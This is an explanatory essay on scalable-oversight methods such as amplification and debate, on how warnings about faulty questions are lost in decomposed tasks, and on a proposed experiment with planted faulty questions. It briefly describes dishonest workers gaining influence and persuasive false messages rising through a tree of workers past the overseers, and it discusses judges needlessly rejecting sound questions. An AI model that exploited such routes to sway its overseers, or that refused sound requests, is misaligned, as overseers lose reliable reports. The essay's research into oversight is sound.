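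A worker who sees the problem may have no permitted way to report it. If the form accepts only "yes" or "no", the worker will write "yes". In the 2018 toy experiments on amplification, an assistant could return "?" but couldn't give a reason. If the worker attaches a note, the person one level up still has to combine several replies into a short answer to a different question. That person may leave the note out because it isn't relevant to that question.

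Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 20 workers each have a 5 per cent chance of noticing that the original question is faulty, independently of each other. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Now suppose a warning has to pass through three levels, and has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each. A given worker then has a 0.05 × 0.5³ chance of getting a warning to the top, or 0.625 per cent, and the chance that any of the 20 succeeds is

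1 − (1 − 0.00625)²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

The table gives the chance that at least one warning reaches the top for other depths and rates of survival.

| Chance that a warning survives each level | One level | Three levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% | 56% | 40% | 28% |
| 95% | 62% | 58% | 55% |

Making the workers twice as observant would raise the figure from 12 per cent to only 22 per cent. Keeping the same workers but raising the survival rate to 95 per cent would bring it to 58 per cent. A designer should therefore usually fix the reporting before looking for better workers.

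Even 12 per cent is too high, because it assumes that the workers notice problems independently and that each warning is passed on independently. In an AI system, the workers are likely to be copies of one model, so if one overlooks a stop command, the others probably will too. If all 20 notice the same things, the chance that anyone notices falls from 64 to 5 per cent. The warnings also travel together. If all 20 workers report through the same three people, and each of the three either passes on every warning or drops every warning, the 12 per cent falls to 8. With both problems, it falls to 0.6 per cent.

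### Judging an argument one step at a time

No experiment has measured these rates for faulty questions. The closest evidence comes from Ought, a research organisation that tested whether people can do complex thinking in small, separate pieces.

In one experiment, Ought (2020) asked experts to read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Each expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims, and supported each of those with quotations. A second expert could attack any step with quotations from the same review. The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step. Some judged whether the quotations supported a smaller claim. Others had to assume the smaller claims were true and say how likely the main claim then was. The system accepted a main claim only if the judges thought every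 step was likely to be valid.

Unlike the vibration example, this design had somebody check how the parts fitted together. The results were modest. Using 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, the method at its best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and with other settings only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, even false ones.

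Ought then examined the nine false claims accepted under a middling setting. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. For example, one main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges who looked directly at the step from the smaller claims to the main claim still accepted it.

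The second expert could see the gap but couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotations and the review contains no sentence like "I am not talking about the politics." A worker who can answer only "yes" or "no" to the vibration question has the same problem. Ought suggested letting the second expert make claims as well, but had not tested this.

Some of the original claims were faulty. Of the 21 wrong verdicts under that setting, Ought attributed eight partly to a main claim that was ambiguous or not clearly false, although an expert who had read the whole review had been at least 90 per cent sure of it. The scoring counted these as failures of the judges. Judges had no way to reply that a claim had no clear meaning, and a judge who saw only one step could hardly have known.

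### Inheriting other people's work

Ought had earlier tried a simpler way to divide work. Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone new. They started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. Most of the puzzles would have taken one person 20 to 90 minutes. The players were new to this way of working and Ought ran no controlled comparison, so the result mostly shows that relay work is hard for beginners.

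On one puzzle, 41 people took turns working on code in which one line handled the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last person finished. Everyone could read both the puzzle and the code, but ten minutes was barely enough time to understand the earlier work, let alone question it. A false premise in the puzzle might have lasted just as long.

One player recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But someone who writes the test without understanding the puzzle can't tell whether the puzzle makes sense. So the sub-questions that are easiest to hand out are the least likely to prompt a warning that the original question is flawed.

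### What book summaries lost

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger scale. They trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to summarise whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. To give the model some context, the team also showed it its summaries of earlier parts of the book.

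People could supervise this without reading the books, because they only had to compare two summaries of a short text. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read each book to collect the same data would have cost more than 50 times as much. The summaries were sensible, and for about 5 per cent of books they matched the quality of human-written ones, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context.

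The team also compared summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The best human summary begins with his childhood and covers his marriage and early career. The best summary from the fully trained model begins with his victory in 2008. The best summary from a simpler version trained only to imitate people mentions that Obama "introduces Laura", who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is or why she matters.

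A warning about the question is a detail of this sort. Suppose a system summarises a year of factory logs in the same way, and one passage records that the controller sent a stop command to a healthy pump. The model typically combined 10 to 13 summaries at a time, so that line could be dropped for lack of space at that step or at the next level. Training would not have discouraged this, because the team rewarded each summary separately, and a model that left out the crucial line was not penalised when the final summary turned out wrong.

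GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, while current models can take in a whole book, so a designer could now avoid this particular loss by not splitting the text. But decomposition is meant for tasks too large for any overseer to take in at once, and on those tasks somebody still has to decide what to leave out. Wu and colleagues point out that the tree lets a person who doubts a statement in the final summary trace it back, level by level, to the original passage. But if a warning has been dropped from the summary, the reader has no statement to trace.

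Greater depth also makes ordinary errors more likely. When EleutherAI, a research group, had a language model do arithmetic by splitting up nested sums, mistakes increased with depth because the final answer depended on every step being right. If each of twenty independent steps is right 95 per cent of the time, all twenty will be right only 36 per cent of the time. Adding levels to make each question easier therefore also adds steps that can go wrong and levels at which a warning can be lost.

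### Does the trouble come from people or from splitting?

In a 2022 essay, John Wentworth, who wrote the story about the fusion generator, argued that such results were predictable. He called HCH an "infinite bureaucracy" and said anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knew how badly people divide up thinking. He added that bureaucracies don't lack good intentions, since most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help. He also said the essay was deliberately one-sided and harsher than his considered view.

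One of Wentworth's examples is a contract drawn up by a business owner, who knows what the business needs but not the law, and a lawyer who doesn't know the business. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to produce a much better contract than the two of them together. The example also applies to faulty questions, because the owner may ask for a clause that solves the wrong problem, and the lawyer may draft it perfectly without knowing enough about the business to object.

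A commenter with experience of engineering projects described the same difficulty. The best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm, and sometimes to realise that the team had misunderstood the customer's requirements. People could find these solutions only because they understood much of each other's work. The commenter thought that ten people who constantly explained things to one another could do this, but that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not.

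Rohin Shah replied that AI systems differ from companies in ways that should help. Copies of one model have less office politics. A designer can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Amplification can also be far larger than any company, since a hundred rounds with two sub-questions each approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers. Another researcher, Wei Dai, noted that economists usually trace the inefficiency of organisations to people's differing interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that even people who share a goal struggle to tell which part of the work caused a failure, and that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

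The lack of politics helps less with faulty questions than it might seem, because the worker who read the log was not hiding the stop command to protect a department. Shah's argument about cooperation is more useful here, because if a designer finds a good way for workers to report a faulty question, every copy can use it.

Wentworth also warned that a persuasive message can rise through a huge tree of workers whether or not it is true. One worker might ignore the task and write that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and each level will pass the message on if it is persuasive enough. With enough workers, the messages that reach the top will be the most persuasive ones. A rule that every warning must be passed up would therefore let through many persuasive false alarms along with the stop command.

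### Asking about the premise first

The easiest remedy is to check the premise first. Before asking about vibration, the expert asks, "Did either the pump or the valve cause the shutdown?" This is the same remedy as debating the premise before the main question. In a tree, it also means the answer goes directly to the person who can act on it and doesn't have to pass up through three levels.

Some automated fact-checkers already work in a similar way. One system from 2025 splits a statement into small claims, searches for evidence on each, and judges each before judging the whole. Given "The pump failed because of wear," such a system could check "The pump failed" separately. Fact-checkers also rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, such as by replacing "it" with "the pump". The rewritten claim gives a worker the names and dates needed to find the right log, but not the reason the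 manager is asking.

The joining premises need the same treatment, because they may contain an assumption that the expert never wrote down. If each question splits into three, a tree with three levels of sub-questions has 39 sub-questions and 13 splits, so one extra question about the joining rule at each split would increase the work by a third. That is manageable, but Ought's judges, who had to say how likely the conclusion was, show that people can examine a bad joining step and still accept it. It may work better to ask for a counterexample, such as "What else could have made the log record vibration?" or "If there was no vibration, what could have stopped the line besides the valve?" A worker who answers the second question with "the controller" has found the missing option without being told that one was missing. Nobody has compared asking for a likelihood with asking for a counterexample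 on faulty questions.

### Letting workers reject their question

Every worker should be able to reject a sub-question instead of answering it, saying what is wrong with it and what is actually true. The system should send the worker's exact words to the top in a separate list, so that nobody in between can shorten them. This would bring the survival rate in the table close to 100 per cent.

Permission to object would not have been enough for the vibration question, because the question itself had nothing wrong with it. The worker also needs to see the original question and the rule for combining the answers. A worker who reads "If the log recorded vibration, we will blame the pump" just before finding the stop command has a reason to object. But each worker then has more to read, and the subquestions are no longer self-contained. Some researchers value narrow tasks for safety, because a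 system is easier to monitor when each part does only its own job. Inviting every worker to comment on the purpose of the whole task gives each one more influence, including any that are dishonest.

False alarms add up across workers, as they do across repeated checks of a question. If each of 20 workers wrongly rejects 1 per cent of sound questions, and their errors are independent, 18 per cent of sound questions will get at least one false warning.

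As in debate, the top level should therefore treat a rejection only as a reason to investigate. It can group rejections that make the same point, but should not give a point more weight because many copies of one model made it. Requiring each worker to cite evidence, such as a line in the log, makes rejections easier to check and group. It also removes some of the advantage of a persuasive message, because a second worker can look up the line without reading the first worker's argument.

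### Letting the top level change the question

A confirmed warning is useful only if the person at the top can act on it. Wiśniewski distinguishes static decomposition, which fixes all the sub-questions in advance, from dynamic decomposition, in which later sub-questions depend on earlier answers. Amplification is dynamic, but in Wiśniewski's account even a dynamic decomposition keeps the same principal question. The expert who learns about the controller can ask better sub-questions, but must still name the pump or the valve as the final answer.

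The expert should be free to return a different question and its answer: "It was neither. You should ask why the controller misread its sensor, and the likely reason is a loose cable." Without limits, though, an expert could replace a difficult question with an easier one. The system should keep the original wording, state which premise failed and on what evidence, and let the manager accept or refuse the new question. If the manager refuses, the expert can continue with the original.

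The finished model learns only from final answers, so a designer who cleans up the training data by deleting every example without a direct answer would remove the examples that teach the model to object.

### Knowing what the system knows

The remedies so far rely on somebody asking for the right check or passing on a warning. Christiano has proposed a more ambitious requirement for oversight, called universality, which is roughly that the overseer must know everything the system knows. More precisely, the overseer fails the requirement if learning of any belief we could reasonably attribute to the system would lead us to correct the overseer. If an AI system recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, the overseer should know about those consequences too.

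This would handle some faulty questions. If any part of the system understands that the controller stopped the line, a universal overseer understands it too and will not believe that the pump failed, even though the worker who read the log was asked only about vibration. The overseer would also know that the joining rule was false if the system knew it. But the overseer must also be allowed to report what it knows. If it knows about the controller but may only return "the pump" or "the valve", it will knowingly return a false answer.

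Universality also cannot give the system knowledge it lacks. If no worker opens the controller's log, the system and its overseer can share the manager's false belief and still meet the requirement. How a question is split determines which records the workers read, so a faulty question can keep the relevant facts out of the system.

Universality also does not make the overseer raise a point nobody asks about, such as whether the fusion generator could become a bomb. It therefore works best alongside the fixed question about what the asker would want to know, and that question still needs a statement of the asker's goal.

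Nobody has yet shown how to build a universal overseer. One obstacle is amplification's counterpart to obfuscated arguments, in which an expert splits a question into parts that the model cannot answer reliably. The resulting tree can look just like a good one until someone checks all of it.

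## Testing a protocol with faulty questions planted in it

Most debate experiments excluded faulty questions as far as they could. To test whether a protocol exposes such questions, researchers have to plant some and count how many are found. Nobody seems to have published such a test of debate in which the judge can reject the question, though a few experiments come close.

### The nearest existing experiments

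*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models decline to answer questions that have no definite answer. It compared several methods, including a form of assigned debate from *Counterfactual Debating with Preset Stances for Hallucination Elimination of LLMs* (2024). In this debate, each possible answer gets an agent that must justify it, even if it is wrong. A critic attacks the justification, the agent keeps defending its answer, and another model judges the exchanges. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each method declined to answer.

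| Question set | Unanswerable questions | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 in assigned debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 84 | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| KUQ (limits of knowledge) | 500 | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| AVeriTeC (claims to fact-check) | 156 | 27.6% | 37.2% |
| AbstainQA (academic multiple choice) | 500 | 42.0% | 58.4% |

Debate did slightly worse on the first two sets, though by only three questions on TruthfulQA. Two smaller models also did worse with debate on both. GPT-4.1 did better with debate on the two sets that list declining as a possible answer. AbstainQA includes "I don't know", and AVeriTeC has labels for missing and conflicting evidence. Perhaps debate helps when an agent can be assigned to defend "I don't know", but the experiment did not test this, and one of the smaller models did worse with debate on AVeriTeC too.

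"Unanswerable" also covers more than "faulty", because it includes sound questions whose answers nobody knows. Nguyen and colleagues separated the results by type only for single models and for their own method. GPT-4.1 on its own declined 84.5 per cent of questions with false premises but only 27.6 per cent of those that lacked necessary context, so an average over all types could hide a large effect of debate on one type.

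Their own method has two agents discuss the question before it is answered. One proposes angles on it, and the other criticises them. For example, "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" could be about the novel or the real cathedral, but several models replied "Quasimodo" without asking which. With two agents, the system declined 96.4 per cent of the unanswerable TruthfulQA questions, compared with 77.4 per cent when a single agent chose the angles. On the other sets, adding the second agent changed the figure by between −0.4 and +9 points. Discussing the question first therefore looks worth testing in debate, where the agents would also have an incentive to win.

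An agent's doubts may not last through a debate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tracked debating agents that answered "UNKNOWN" in one round. On financial questions, 75 per cent of them gave a definite answer in the next round, but on medical questions only 11 per cent did. These were ordinary benchmark questions, so many of the switches may have been improvements. On a faulty question, the same switch would remove the warning that something was wrong. Low confidence can't be relied on as a warning instead, because confidence rose by 10.5 points over debates that ended in a wrong answer and by only 5.5 points over those that ended in a right one.

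*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier can approve another model's answer, ask for a revision or abstain. The system also abstains if the two models still disagree after three rounds. That rule would not help the factory manager if both models believed the pump had failed, because they would agree.

Some of the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran contained faulty questions by accident. These questions contributed to about three wrong verdicts in debates and one in consultancies, far too few to compare the two.

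### Checking premises one at a time

The best evidence on decomposition comes from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. The methods they tested included several that list a question's premises, check each one and then write a reply. They scored every method on both sound and faulty questions. In almost every setting, methods that caught more false premises also "corrected" more true ones.

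The models had most trouble with checking premises. Wang and colleagues tested this step alone by giving models the correct list of premises. On questions built from Wikidata, a public database, Gemini 3 Flash with web search recognised 93.7 per cent of the false premises but accepted only 76.3 per cent of the true ones. On questions about cancer, the figures were 96 and 31 per cent. Even at the 76.3 per cent rate, a sound question with three premises would pass all three checks only 44 per cent of the time (0.763³), if the errors were independent. A protocol that has workers check every premise first could therefore reject most sound questions.

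Wang and colleagues also read 100 questions that real users had put to chatbots and found false premises in about 13. With a sample that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 21 per cent. They used 13 per cent to combine each method's average scores on faulty questions (*V*<sub>F</sub>) and sound ones (*V*<sub>T</sub>):

0.13*V*<sub>F</sub> + 0.87*V*<sub>T</sub>.

Simply answering the question was the best method by this measure. But the formula penalizes a missed false premise no more than a needless correction, and for a manager about to replace a working pump, the missed premise would be worse.

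*If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by splitting a claim into sub-questions meant to presuppose nothing. This improved claim checking, but the team did not verify by hand that the sub-questions were free of presuppositions.

### What judge accuracy hides

As with promise problems, perfect verdicts on sound questions don't show how a protocol handles faulty ones. Judge accuracy also has a more general weakness: it can be high without any oversight. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The judge would be very accurate because current models usually choose the right answer to the questions in such experiments.

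They propose measuring what a debater gains by telling the truth. The organisers run the protocol once with a debater arguing for the true answer and once with a debater arguing for a false one. If *p*<sub>⊤</sub> and *p*<sub>⊥</sub> are the probabilities that the judge gives to the debater's answer in the two runs, the agent score difference is

ASD = log *p*<sub>⊤</sub> − log *p*<sub>⊥</sub>.

If the judge believes the truthful debater with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of the two probabilities is about 0.29. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. For OpenTrust the difference is zero, because the judge believes both debaters completely.

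To cover faulty questions, the measure needs two numbers, one for faulty questions and one for sound ones. On a faulty question, the truthful debater rejects the question and the other defends one of the offered answers. On a sound question, the truthful debater gives the right answer and the other rejects the question without good reason. Suppose the judge believes correct rejections with probability 0.7 and answers to faulty questions with probability 0.5. The difference is log 0.7 − log 0.5, or about 0.34. If the same judge believes right answers to sound questions with probability 0.8 and baseless rejections with probability 0.4, the difference for sound questions is about 0.69. Both differences are positive, so honesty is the better strategy on both kinds of question.

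A judge who believes every rejection with probability 0.9 and every answer with probability 0.3 would score 1.10 on faulty questions and −1.10 on sound ones, so reporting only the score on faulty questions would make this judge look excellent.

When the rules allow only "the pump" and "the valve" as answers, rejecting the question gets a probability *p* of zero, and log *p* is minus infinity. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend scores based on squared errors to avoid infinities. If the score is −(1 − *p*)² instead, a debater who rejects the question scores −1, while one who persuades the judge to assign a probability of 0.6 to the pump being at fault scores −0.16. The difference of −0.84 measures how strongly the fixed answers discourage honesty.

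The measure depends on models playing both parts convincingly when told to, as its inventors point out. It also needs questions whose faults the organisers already know.

### Rejecting a question for the wrong reason

Suppose a faulty controller caused a breakdown, and a judge is asked "Was it the pump or the valve?" The judge might reject the question because a debater blamed a power cut. The rejection is correct, but the manager will now inspect the power supply instead of the controller. A test that counts only rejections would score this as a success.

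In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about flawed solutions. They point out that oversight research has mostly tested whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less often whether judges who reject a solution have found the error. They assembled solutions to hard problems in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, with experts' notes on the errors. A model first decides whether a solution is correct. If the solution is flawed, the model must also identify the error, and another model compares its explanation with the expert's.

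One part of the collection contains arguments that correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misidentify its errors, and the model has to explain what is wrong with each argument. A similar set for faulty questions would include debaters who rightly reject the question about the pump and the valve but wrongly blame the power supply. Recchia and colleagues tested models working alone, so nobody yet knows whether a debate helps judges find the real error.

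*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) has usable criteria for grading explanations. A reply must identify the specific error in the premises and explain its nature. It gets no credit for vaguely calling the problem "flawed" or for giving a correct solution without mentioning the error.

Even a correct explanation may have no effect on the result. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), a study of AI reviewers in mathematics, therefore separately checks whether the criticism was right, whether it changed the next solution and whether that change repaired the mistake. For faulty questions, organisers can record whether a debater named the fault, whether the judge accepted it and whether the verdict told the asker about it. If debaters name the fault in 70 of 100 faulty questions but only 20 verdicts mention it, most of the failures happen after the debaters have named the fault, so improving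 the debaters is not the main priority.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody has run the design proposed below. Each faulty question needs to be paired with a sound question that is as similar as possible. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) did this for missing options by giving single models the same questions with either one correct and one incorrect answer or two incorrect answers. The factory examples suggest pairs for all four faults.

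| Fault | Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Why did the pump fail?", with records of a burnt-out pump | The same question, with records of a healthy pump that the controller switched off |
| Missing option | "Was it the pump or the controller?" | "Was it the pump or the valve?", with the same records |
| Unclear meaning | "Is the plant safe to enter?" | "Is the plant safe?" |
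| Framing that misses the purpose | "Which cheaper pump should we buy?", from a manager who has to cut costs | The same question, from a manager who wants to prevent shutdowns |

Where possible, the sound and faulty versions of a question have the same wording and differ only in the records or the purpose, so that nobody can spot the fault from the phrasing. Both the debaters and the judge see the purpose, but only the debaters see the records. Experts who did not write the questions should check both versions. The sound versions need this check too, since experts marked only 222 of the 319 medical items in *FindTheFlaws* as reliable. No judge should see both versions of a pair.

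The same questions then go through four arms:

1. Fixed answers: each debater defends an assigned answer, and the judge must pick one.
2. A "neither" option: the judge may also reject the question and give a reason, but the debaters gain nothing from a rejection.
3. Rewarded challenges: a debater wins if the judge accepts its challenge to the question and pays a fine if the judge does not.
4. A single model: one model answers or rejects the question before the same judge, with as much computing power as the two debaters together.

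Giving each arm equal computing power ensures that debate does not win merely by producing more text. Elasky and colleagues tried a similar control in their programming experiments by adding a second independent consultant, but this did not close the gap with debate. They also kept the proposer's initial answers the same across formats, and organisers could do the same wherever the arms allow it.

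Models that only read about a reward in their instructions may ignore it, so in the third arm the organisers need to train the debaters on the reward, or at least generate several speeches and keep the ones that score best. The organisers could test an amplification system the same way, with one arm in which workers see only their sub-question and another in which they also see the original question and can reject it.

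### What to count

Four measures cover the main ways of succeeding and failing:

- Detection is the share of faulty questions that the judge rejects.
- False rejection is the share of sound questions that the judge rejects.
- Correct naming is the share of all faulty questions that the judge rejects for the planted fault.
- Accuracy is the share of sound questions that the judge answers correctly.

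Organisers have to report detection and false rejection together, because a protocol can improve on one by doing worse on the other. In a trial on 200 questions, Nguyen and colleagues changed only how readily their system abstained. At the most cautious setting, it declined 88 per cent of the unanswerable questions and correctly answered 40 per cent of the answerable ones. At the least cautious setting, it declined 28 per cent and correctly answered 57 per cent.

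Detection is zero by design in the fixed-answer arm, so the organisers should also ask the judge, once the verdict is final, whether anything was wrong with the question. An AI judge can be asked after every debate because it can start each one afresh. Human judges would begin looking for faults once asked, so they should be asked only after their last debate.

Graders should not know which arm an explanation came from. They should also look closely at apparent false rejections, because debaters may have found a real fault that the organisers missed, as happened with the BigCodeBench programming tasks.

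### How many questions it takes

Suppose one arm detects 40 per cent of faulty questions and another 60 per cent. The number of faulty questions needed in each arm to tell them apart is about

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p̄* is their average. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference of this size, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is none. With 0.4 and 0.6, *n* is 97. Comparing the arms on each of the four faults separately takes 97 questions of each kind, or 388 in all. The formula assumes that each arm gets different questions. If all arms share the same ones, a paired analysis will usually need fewer.

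Small differences in false rejection are harder to measure. Telling a rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent takes 435 sound questions per arm. A realistic mix would supply enough of these, since a set in which 13 per cent of the questions were faulty would have about 650 sound questions alongside 97 faulty ones. Judges given a set that was half faulty would learn to expect faults far more often than they would in ordinary use.

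With 97 faulty questions per arm, the margin of error on the difference between two designs would be about 14 percentage points either way, so a tie would not show that they are equally good.

### Which results would favour which design

| Design | Results in its favour | Results against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Judges name the fault afterwards about as often as in the other arms, and accuracy on sound questions is higher | Judges return confident verdicts on faulty questions and notice nothing wrong |
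| "Neither" option | Correct naming rises well above the single model's, with few false rejections | Judges rarely use the option, or use it without being able to name the fault |
| Rewarded challenges | Correct naming rises further than with "neither", and false rejection hardly changes | Detection and false rejection rise together, or accuracy falls because debaters neglect the answer |
| Single model | It matches the best debate arm on all four measures | It misses faults that debaters bring to light |

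How much false rejection is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 13 per cent of questions are faulty, raising detection from 40 to 60 per cent catches 26 more faulty questions in every 1,000. Each percentage point added to the false rejection rate means that 8.7 more sound questions are rejected. If both mistakes are equally bad, a rise of three points in false rejection cancels the whole gain. If missing a fault is ten times as bad as rejecting a sound question, it would take a rise of almost 30 points to cancel it.

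Organisers can plant only the faults they think of, and debaters might spot these more easily than faults nobody has noticed. Questions whose faults were discovered by accident would make a harder test. Google DeepMind's Lean collection could supply them, with the old and new versions of each corrected statement used as a pair. The debaters would have to be models trained before the corrections appeared, since newer models might remember them.
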